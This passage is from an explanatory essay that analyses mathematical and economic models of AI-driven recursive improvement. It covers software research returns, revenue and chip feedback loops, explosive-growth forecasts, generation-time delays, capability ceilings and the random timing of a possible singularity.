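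The model also leaves out experimental compute. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research effort that includes it and has grown about 3.2-fold a year. With that measure, the efficiency return would be 0.8, below the threshold. On the other hand, the model cannot represent fully automated research. If AI chooses research directions better than humans do, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency, so it may miss an explosion driven by that ability.

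Progress may not be fast even in a draw that meets both conditions. If λ is 1 and the efficiency return is 1.07, the long-run growth exponent is about 1.07. With that exponent and the recent 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency as the starting rate, the simple equation gives a singularity in about 17 years.

The more useful result may be that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The remaining uncertainty comes from how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

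### Growth spurts

Tadepalli assumes that a given percentage gain in technology always removes the same percentage of the remaining human tasks. Real progress may be less even. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help with some parts of building a model more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times more efficient, the whole run needs 45% less compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement raises it to only 1.98 times the starting level, and no further progress on that process can take it past 2. Early on, AI progress might speed up enough to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but it would then stall unless AI also began to improve the other process.

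A spurt can also end because a process approaches its limit. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already achieve half of the maximum efficiency, AI can improve them at most twofold. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

A few months of accelerating progress therefore don't show that the feedback loop will keep accelerating. It would help to know which parts of model-building are improving and how much further they can improve.

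### Which tasks still need people

There is little public evidence on how much of the research humans still do. In 2026, Anthropic sorted its own research work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. But it published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks still need humans. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it develops the AI systems doing the work.

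Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. METR employs the paper's lead author and supported the work. Jones makes a similar point from economics. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These are informed judgements, and neither paper presents them as measurements of current systems.

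The part of TasteVal that hid the scoring method from the models comes closest to a test. The models did worse there, which fits the expectation about checking but could have been chance.

METR's time horizons don't fill the gap. According to Tadepalli, METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike much real work, are automatically scored, have a clear scope and need little outside context. The average task has 3.2 of the sixteen features METR uses to rate how messy a task is. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while AI made little progress on research tasks that lack a clear goal or a quick way to check the answer.

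## What if AI progress pays for its own compute?

The models discussed so far assume that compute is either fixed or grows at a steady rate, regardless of AI progress. But companies buy chips partly because AI is improving. Better AI systems bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. AI systems can also help design and manufacture better chips, so that each dollar buys more compute. If these links are strong, the exponential trend in compute is partly a result of AI progress, and compute growth would speed up or slow down with it.

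### A loop through revenue

Suppose first that chips don't improve and that a company spends a constant share of its revenue on them. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute, CA, rises by 1%. The algorithms and the stock of compute then feed each other:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = s\,(CA)^{\varepsilon}$$

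The constant s sets how much compute the company initially adds each year. With ε = 0.6, doubling effective compute raises revenue, and therefore yearly chip purchases, by 52%.

We can find the threshold by asking whether growth could support itself at a constant rate. If the AI workforce, CA, grows at rate n, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at (λ/β)n, by the rule for human research. Compute eventually grows as fast as the money that buys it, at εn. These two rates have to add up to n. If λ/β + ε is less than 1, they fall short and growth fades unless something outside the loop supports it. If the sum is greater than 1, they overshoot and growth accelerates. The condition for a singularity is therefore

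$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \varepsilon > 1$$

A return to research of 0.5 is far too low for a singularity with fixed compute, and it gives exponential growth if compute grows steadily. Combined with an ε of 0.6, the same return gives a singularity, even though the revenue loop would fade by itself if algorithms stopped improving. At a return of 0.8, ε only has to exceed 0.2, so each doubling of effective compute has to raise revenue by more than 15%.

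### A loop through better chips

Now let AI researchers work on chips as well, and write λ_H and β_H for the two exponents of chip research. If AI does all of that research, compute per dollar grows at (λ_H/β_H)n, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \frac{\lambda_H}{\beta_H} + \varepsilon > 1$$

Trammell and Korinek give a figure of about 5 for the return to semiconductor research, much larger than any estimate for software. Taken literally, this figure implies a singularity even with a constant budget for chips and no progress in algorithms, much as Solomonoff and Moravec imagined.

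There are good reasons not to take this figure literally. It ignores help from other fields, and it comes from decades when the industry kept building more expensive factories and test equipment. AI researchers would need that equipment too. If thinking can't replace it, the amount of equipment limits chip research, just as experimental compute could limit software research, and enlarging the AI workforce eventually stops helping. Chips may also run into physical limits. The chip loop is the strongest of the three on paper, but its actual strength depends on how much chip research AI can do without new factories.

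### Many loops at once

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out the rule for any number of technologies and stocks that improve one another. As Cunningham and colleagues set it out, each entry in a table, or matrix, is the percentage by which one quantity's rate of improvement rises when another quantity is 1% higher. Suppose there are only two technologies, with this matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

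The diagonal entries are the growth exponents each technology would have alone. With an exponent of 0.8, each would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. The off-diagonal entries measure how much each technology helps the other.

If both technologies are 1% higher, each improves 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1% faster. If one is 1% higher and the other 1% lower, the effects partly cancel, so the first improves 0.5% faster and the second 0.5% slower. These factors, 1.1 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of the matrix, the amounts by which it scales certain mixes of changes without changing their proportions. Growth accelerates by itself when the largest, or dominant, eigenvalue exceeds 1, as it does here, even though neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone.

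Starting from one doubling a year, the two technologies reach a singularity after 14.4 years. Either one would have grown only 243-fold in that time if the other had stood still. Because the smaller eigenvalue is below 1, the two growth rates converge even if one technology starts out growing faster.

Each technology has to help the other. If the first helped the second but the second didn't help the first, both eigenvalues would be 0.8, however large the one-way effect. With two-way effects of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the dominant eigenvalue would be exactly 1 and growth would be exponential. A weak link between revenue and chips can therefore matter a great deal when the software loop is close to its threshold, but hardly at all when software is far below it. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.6, the matrix for algorithms and compute also has a dominant eigenvalue of 1.1.

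### Three channels

Cunningham and colleagues apply the rule to a model with algorithms, data and separate stocks of compute for training, experiments and inference. Growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1. The first is the familiar software loop. In the second, which doesn't involve algorithms, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable. The third combines the two. Better algorithms raise output, which pays for the experiments and AI researchers that improve the algorithms further.

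Output here can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The condition assumes that 1% more output makes compute and data accumulate 1% faster. If AI had no effect on output, only the software loop would remain.

The channel through training compute is the easiest to quantify. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1% more training compute raises capability by about 6.5% of a point. For the channel to sustain itself without help from algorithms or data, each extra point would have to raise output by about 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and a gain of that size would have to raise output nearly twelvefold. A fast-growing company's budget could conceivably grow that much, but it would be absurd to expect it of a country's GDP. The economic loop can therefore be strong while AI is a small part of the economy, and become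 much weaker once AI companies need the whole economy to grow with them.

### The case for explosive growth

The strongest argument that the wider loop could also work is that AI could remove labour as a limit on growth. Investment can produce more machines but not more people, so growth in the number of workers limits growth in output. If AI can replace human workers, investment can produce workers too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined what would follow. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak, roughly ten times the usual rate.

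Their first model has the same structure as the loop through revenue. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when machines, AI workers and everything else that investment can produce increase by 1%. Growth is hyperbolic if d plus the economy-wide return to research exceeds 1. They take the return to be 0.32, so d has to exceed 0.68. Doubling every factory and worker should double output, which suggests that d is close to 1. It would be lower if production needed inputs that nobody can copy, such as land. Even if such inputs accounted for a quarter of output, d would be 0.75 and growth would still be hyperbolic. That holds only if other inputs can replace land reasonably well, because an essential input in fixed supply would eventually cap output.

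Explosive growth doesn't require a singularity. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology never improves, and the economy just invests in more AI workers and machines. Growth is then exponential, and its rate depends on the cost of an AI worker. They put that cost at about 15,000 dollars, using 2023 chip prices and assuming that AI needs as much computation as a mid-range estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, the same equation gives growth of only about 6%. The calculation also ignores the cost of robots and assumes that chips wear out slowly. If chips lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output to keep growing by 30%.

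A single wave of automation could also produce explosive growth for a while. If AI made nine tenths of all tasks practically free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold, by the formula for partial automation of research. Spread evenly over less than 17 years, that would be growth of more than 30% a year. If a quarter of tasks were left to people and the elasticity were one third, output could rise only eightfold, and growth would average less than 30% a year if the change took more than eight years.

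Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what might prevent explosive growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and only 1.5% of habitable land is built up, so they think output could rise about a hundredfold before energy or land became a hard limit. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years, and they see no strong reason why AI could not help double that. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to coordinate for decades while giving up enormous gains. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

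Those judgements depend on AI being able to do nearly all human work, including physical work. Much of the reassurance about energy and land is also about how large the economy could become, but the speed of the loop depends on how fast people and machines can build power stations.

### A simulated economy that invests in AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the whole loop. Spending on chips, factories and research into hardware and software adds effective compute, which the economy divides between training and inference. Training larger models extends the range of tasks that AI can do, while inference adds AI workers to tasks it can already do. The additional work raises output, and the economy can consume the extra output or invest it in more AI.

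An imaginary planner makes that choice to maximise the value of all future consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation will require, so it invests heavily long before the benefits arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, more than a fifth of yearly output can go back into AI even when the planner is uncertain how much work AI will eventually be able to do. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast that reviewed the model when it was new, were startled that its default settings gave global growth of 23% in 2027.

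Real investors don't have a planner's foresight, and a company that pays for research doesn't capture all of its benefits. Users of *GATE* can add both problems to the model, and each tends to delay investment. The model also makes it more expensive to add compute quickly, and sets upper limits on the efficiency of hardware and software. But it leaves out shortages of data and competition between AI companies.

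*GATE* holds technology outside AI constant, so it can't show whether the economic loop ends in a singularity. Its developers at Epoch AI explain that, under many settings, letting AI improve technology in general would produce hyperbolic growth. Future consumption would become infinite, and the planner couldn't sensibly compare plans. The very fast growth in the simulation therefore comes from accumulating chips and AI workers. It leaves out AI's effect on research in general, which many economists consider the most important effect.

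### Economists who expect bottlenecks

Potlogea and Ho, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast such forecasts with one from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% in total over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for only a small share of tasks in that time. Jones's weak-link forecasts are also far below GATE's, although he expects machines to take over more and more work.

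These forecasts disagree more about how much work AI will do, and when, than about growth theory. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if every task is essential, automating tasks at a constant pace brings slow growth at first and very fast growth when the last bottlenecks disappear. Slow growth in the early years would therefore fit both views.

Surveys so far show that AI has had little effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. These expectations are close to Acemoglu's forecast, but executives may not anticipate what later systems can do.

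### Who pays for the chips now

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Trammell and Korinek used an estimate of 2.3-fold, which covered only Nvidia chips. The compute in leading training runs has risen 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Recent training figures are much less certain because companies rarely publish them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a 90% interval of 1.5- to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

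If the compute used in training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, the largest run's share of the world's compute would double about every two years and three months, unless companies trained for longer. That can't go on indefinitely, so growth in training compute eventually has to slow to the growth rate of the chip stock.

The revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is a notable exception. If the chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold. These rates give a rough guess of 0.48 for ε. The revenue loop would then accelerate if the return to software research exceeded 0.52, even if chips didn't improve. But this estimate assumes that AI progress caused all the revenue growth. Some of it came from customers learning to use AI and companies finding new ways to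 sell it, which could happen even if the models didn't improve.

Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of what AI companies spend, so revenue doesn't pay for most of the chips. This can make the loop faster, because a company with a promising model can raise money for new data centres before the model has earned anything. It also makes the loop harder to measure and easier to break. Investors' money belongs inside the loop only if they are responding to AI progress. If they are responding to one another's optimism instead, the money could stop while AI was still improving. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more money a company can raise when its models improve.

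Users may gain far more from AI than they pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and the total was well above AI companies' revenue. Companies can buy chips only with the part of this value that they collect, or that investors expect them to collect later.

### Why the loop through money is slow

Companies can adopt a better algorithm almost at once, but to turn extra revenue into compute they have to order processors and fast memory chips, wait for them to be made, construct a building with cooling, and connect it to enough electric power. When existing chip factories are full, further growth has to wait for new ones, which take years to build and equip. Until then, extra spending can't increase the supply of chips and may only raise their price.

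Local opposition causes further delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years.

The loop would be slow even if suppliers delivered chips on the day a company ordered them, because revenue only adds to the existing stock of chips. Suppose the stock is doubling every seven months and an unexpected advance doubles all later purchases. After seven months, the stock is 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. After fourteen months it is 75% larger, and it gradually approaches twice the old path. By contrast, an algorithm that doubles efficiency doubles the AI workforce immediately. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly for this reason.

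A larger stock of chips may also be less useful for training than its size suggests, because some calculations have to wait for the results of others, however many chips are available. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations.

### When spending can't outgrow the economy

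Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year at the rate Genewein and colleagues give, so spending has to grow about 2.2-fold a year for the stock of compute to grow 3.3-fold. If spending on AI compute starts at 1% of world output and the economy grows by 3% a year, spending would reach a fifth of output, roughly the share in GATE, after about four years and all of it after about six. Growth in spending therefore has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP".

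Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, growth in the stock of compute gradually slows to about 1.55-fold a year, driven by cheaper computing and 3% economic growth. If chips don't wear out, the stock is still growing at about 2.1-fold a year after one year and 1.7-fold after three.

If AI does all the software research, the earlier formula for steadily growing compute implies that algorithmic efficiency also grows more slowly in the long run. At a return of 0.5, its growth falls from 3.3-fold to about 1.55-fold a year. At a return of 0.8, it falls from about 120-fold to less than 6-fold a year.

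The revenue loop weakens at the same time. While AI companies are small, they can triple their revenue by taking a larger share of what customers and investors spend. Once that share stops rising, their budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, and ε becomes the effect of 1% more effective compute on total output. On current evidence, that effect is close to zero. With a software return of 0.6 and no contribution from better chips, an ε of 0.48 puts the loop above the threshold, while an ε of 0.1 puts it well below. The loop could therefore accelerate for several years and then settle into compound growth, unless by then AI has taken over enough work to speed up the whole economy.

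## Can a feedback loop that takes time reach infinity?

The software loop is faster than the loop through money, but it still takes time, because AI researchers have to design, train and test a new model before it can join the research. The equations for the software loop omit this delay, and Ord argues that leaving it out makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. If each pass through the loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than any exponential but can't become infinite.

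### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Even an instant loop can outrun every exponential without reaching a singularity. Let f(A) be the rate of improvement when the technology is at level A. The simple equation sets f(A) to $kA^p$, and with a power law like this, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. To test other functions, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity takes

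$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity. If it is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite on every date.

Ord's main example is f(A) = A ln A. The percentage growth rate is then ln A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, so the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. Those times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially.

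Growth can be very fast without ever becoming infinite. Suppose f(A) = kA(1 + ln A), with A starting at 1 and initially growing at a rate of one doubling a year. After five years, A is about 29 trillion. With hyperbolic growth, f(A) = kA^1.2, and the same start, A is only 368 after five years but becomes infinite about two years later.

Ord thinks A ln A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more as their number grows, because they benefit from one another's work. But few functions give faster than exponential growth without producing a singularity. A(ln A)² already produces one, and if ideas got slightly harder to find, growth could fall below exponential. If improvements really were instant, Ord would consider this intermediate case of little importance.

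### Growth in steps

In practice, progress comes in steps, because an improvement helps research only once it is in use. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and it varies enormously between kinds of improvement. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model (its scaffold) in seconds. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

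If every trip around the loop takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of trips can finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large those amounts are.

For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. It grows doubly exponentially but never reaches infinity. Growth that is faster than any exponential but stays finite is rare in smooth models, but it is the usual kind of faster-than-exponential growth when each generation takes a fixed time.

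A singularity is still possible if generation times keep shrinking. Ord proves that it happens exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by $2^A$. If the nth generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if that generation adds only 1/n to A.

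Doubling times can keep falling without producing a singularity. Suppose each generation takes a month and successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from a month to half a month, a quarter and an eighth, but A remains finite at any finite time because each generation still takes a month.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In Solomonoff's model of AI researchers improving their own computers, generation times shrink quickly enough for speed to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Moravec later found that a singularity can occur even if speed doesn't double each time. It occurs if the nth generation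 of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. Speed is 32 times its starting level at year four instead of infinite, and it then grows 16-fold a year. This is compound growth, and its rate depends on the length of the floor:

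| Shortest possible doubling | Long-run growth per year | Years to ten doublings (1,000-fold) | Years to twenty doublings (1 million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Singularity at year 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One week | 52 doublings | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| One month | 4,096-fold | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Three months | 16-fold | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| One year | 2-fold | 11 | 21 |

A minimum of one week per generation removes the singularity but delays a millionfold gain by less than three months. A minimum of one year delays it by 17 years. So the length of the shortest possible generation matters far more in practice than whether the model contains an infinity.

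### Delay without compound growth

A floor leads to compound growth only if each trip multiplies A by the same factor. If each trip adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If the factor keeps rising, growth remains faster than any exponential.

The factor keeps rising in the standard equation for automated research when λ exceeds β. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a fixed deployment time D to that equation, so that the AI workforce depends on the technology as it was D months ago:

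$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}A(t-D)^{\lambda}$$

They prove that this equation has no singularity for any D above zero, however large λ is. But A eventually grows doubly exponentially, with its logarithm multiplied by about λ/β every D months.

This example uses the values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, with A initially doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity in the smooth equation after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, and A constant before the start, A is about 50 times its initial level after two years and nearly 5,000 times after three. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would make it 40 times its initial level after two years and 256 times after three. The delay slows early growth and prevents the singularity, but progress still accelerates.

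The proof applies only to a loop in which all AI labour has to wait for deployment, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help researchers immediately.

### How short could a training run become?

The most obvious delay in today's AI research is training. Pretraining a leading model can occupy large data centres for several months, and a shorter period of fine-tuning follows. Forethought treats training time as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the shortage of compute for experiments. If each generation of AI could design only a somewhat better successor and then had to wait months for it to train, the wait would limit the pace of progress.

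A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its next training run. In Forethought's example, a run takes two months, and better algorithms then make training 30 times more efficient. The company could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. If it could repeat this forever, runs would take 60 days, 20 days, a week, two days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into three months.

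Companies also have some choice over how long they train. A long run makes better use of limited hardware, but if progress is very fast, the model could be out of date before it is finished, so shorter runs would become more attractive. AI researchers could also make some improvements without new pretraining, by writing better prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning an existing model or finding ways to modify parts of it. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

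The example needs very large efficiency gains, though. At the recent pace of roughly threefold a year, a 30-fold improvement takes about three years, so the first few generations would have to speed up research a great deal before runs could shrink this quickly.

Making each run shorter than the last is not enough for a singularity either. Runs of 2 months, 1 month, 2/3 of a month, 1/2 a month and so on get ever closer to zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord also considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Very short loops cover only a small part of AI research. For instance, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

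These objections rule out an infinite number of generations, but Forethought doesn't predict that. It claims that progress could become extremely fast, which depends only on how short each generation can get.

### Limits on software and hardware

Other factors limit the level AI can reach. The best possible algorithm may not be a neural network, in which case neural networks would plateau below what the same chips could achieve with a better algorithm. Silicon chips may reach their limit well before computing in general does. Training data may lack information about some kinds of work, especially knowledge that people don't write down. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. Ord adds that an explosion could stop before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it.

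Physics also limits the hardware. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose turning a data centre's electric power, cooling, memory and bandwidth into upper bounds on the rate of improvement. One bound uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. This limits AI progress only if the improvement from each calculation is also limited.

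Forethought accepts that the return to software research must fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. But it sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Human abilities vary widely, which suggests that evolution didn't reach a maximum. Those AI systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room for more efficient learning. Forethought doesn't claim to know how much room there is, but more is likely to remain if full automation arrives sooner.

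### How a plateau changes the curve

A ceiling can leave most of the acceleration intact. Suppose that progress slows smoothly as A approaches a maximum:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}\left(1-\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\right)$$

With p = 1.2, the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches a sixth of the maximum. If the maximum is a million times the starting level, progress accelerates until A has risen about 170,000-fold.

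A gradual loss of returns would limit the acceleration more. Suppose instead that the exponent starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each tenfold gain. It drops below 1 after a 10,000-fold gain, when the growth rate is only 2.5 times its initial value, compared with 6.3 times if the exponent had stayed at 1.2. So how early returns begin to fall matters, as well as how high the ceiling is.

Ord describes a plausible path with a floor on generation time and a ceiling on capability. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't get much shorter, progress becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Growth finally slows as capability approaches its ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the period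 of shrinking generation times well, even though faster exponential growth follows it.

Progress could still follow the hyperbola for several orders of magnitude before falling short of it, and the finite outcome could be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation made AI progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, leaving society a tenth of the time to respond.

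However, a good fit to the past doesn't show when the model will fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow in the 1960s.

People might also slow the loop deliberately. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the equation without delay, moving a constant share of AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would only postpone the singularity. For growth to be exponential instead, the share would have to rise with capability, to 47% after a tenfold gain and 85% after a thousandfold one. Forethought suggests that public reactions could have a similar effect if people imposed restrictions when progress seemed too fast and lifted them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

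### Why a good start proves little

Whether a model has a singularity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels that AI has already reached. Suppose the growth exponent has been 1.2 over a thousandfold gain. The measurements would fit a future where it stays at 1.2, which leads to a singularity, and one where it falls to 0.9 beyond that, which doesn't. Evidence of weak returns can't rule out a singularity either, because returns could improve later.

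Rising growth rates don't settle whether growth is hyperbolic either. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite.

Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose estimating the growth exponent from records of compute, power and benchmark scores, and treating an exponent above 1 as a sign of possible runaway growth. But their mathematical result requires the exponent to stay above 1 at all higher levels, and records cover only the levels already reached, so a measured exponent can't confirm a singularity. A physical limit is stronger evidence because it also applies to levels that nobody has reached yet, so it can rule out a singularity.

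Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how much shorter generation times could become.

### A singularity with a random date

Chance adds further uncertainty, even if the equation is right and its exponents are known. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying A by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement shortens as A rises, in proportion to $A^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$, and doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited.

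In this model, randomness doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. If λ exceeds β, one is certain, and otherwise it is impossible. But the date can vary a great deal, depending on whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few large ones. With the same illustrative values as before, and no deployment delay, the results are:

| Size of each improvement | Average date (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
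|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Differences among hundreds of short waits average out, but one long wait for a big discovery can shift the whole schedule. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

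The forecast doesn't become relatively more precise as the singularity approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the 90% range for the remaining time is always about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average doubling time. A government that needed twelve months to respond and wanted a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months on average. In the example, even the first doubling takes only 4.5 months on average, so a government that started immediately would still have less than a 95% chance of being ready.

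Uncertainty about the exponents has a larger effect. Li and colleagues use an estimate that gives λ/β a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09. Among the values above 1, the median wait for a singularity is about 17 months, but 15% of the waits exceed five years and 7% exceed ten. The average wait is infinite because values barely above 1 imply extremely long waits. The average is therefore no use as a forecast, and the median alone doesn't show the large chance of a much later date.

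### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from a steady exponential. They make the task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement when it arrives, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how much each improvement would shorten the next wait if progress were accelerating. The observer then chooses between the two explanations, with at most a 5% chance of error either way:

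| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the verdict | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 9 days |

If improvements are small, an observer has many waiting times to compare and can see the acceleration while most of the time still remains. With large improvements, the observer has so few to compare that progress is already much faster by the time the acceleration is clear.

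The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to AI research. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes, which would favour early detection. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain at the frontier to two changes.

A real observer would also know less than the one in the model. If the observer didn't know the size of the acceleration, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it in every case, because it could be arbitrarily small. Improvements are hard to count, too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Even the correct manuscripts don't measure how much faster AI research has become.

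Generation times should be easier to observe because companies know when their training runs start and finish. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

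## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of science?

AI research can speed itself up because a better training algorithm can make the next AI researcher cheaper to run or better at its job. Most discoveries in biology and physics don't have this effect. Even if AI systems discover how cells repair their DNA, that knowledge doesn't enlarge the AI workforce for the next round of research. A few findings in other fields do feed back into AI research, such as a better material for chips.

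### Growth without a loop

Let B be the level of knowledge in such a field, and suppose that a constant share of AI researchers works on it. Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} B^{1-\beta}$$

where δ, λ and β now describe that field. Its workforce grows with compute and with AI's algorithms, but not with B. By the rule for human research, the field's long-run growth rate is therefore

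$$g_B = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,(g + g_A)$$

The term in brackets is the growth rate of effective compute. If that rate is steady, knowledge in the field also grows at a steady rate, whatever the return to research. A return of 5, for example, would make knowledge grow five times as fast as effective compute, whereas in AI research a return above 1 leads to a singularity.

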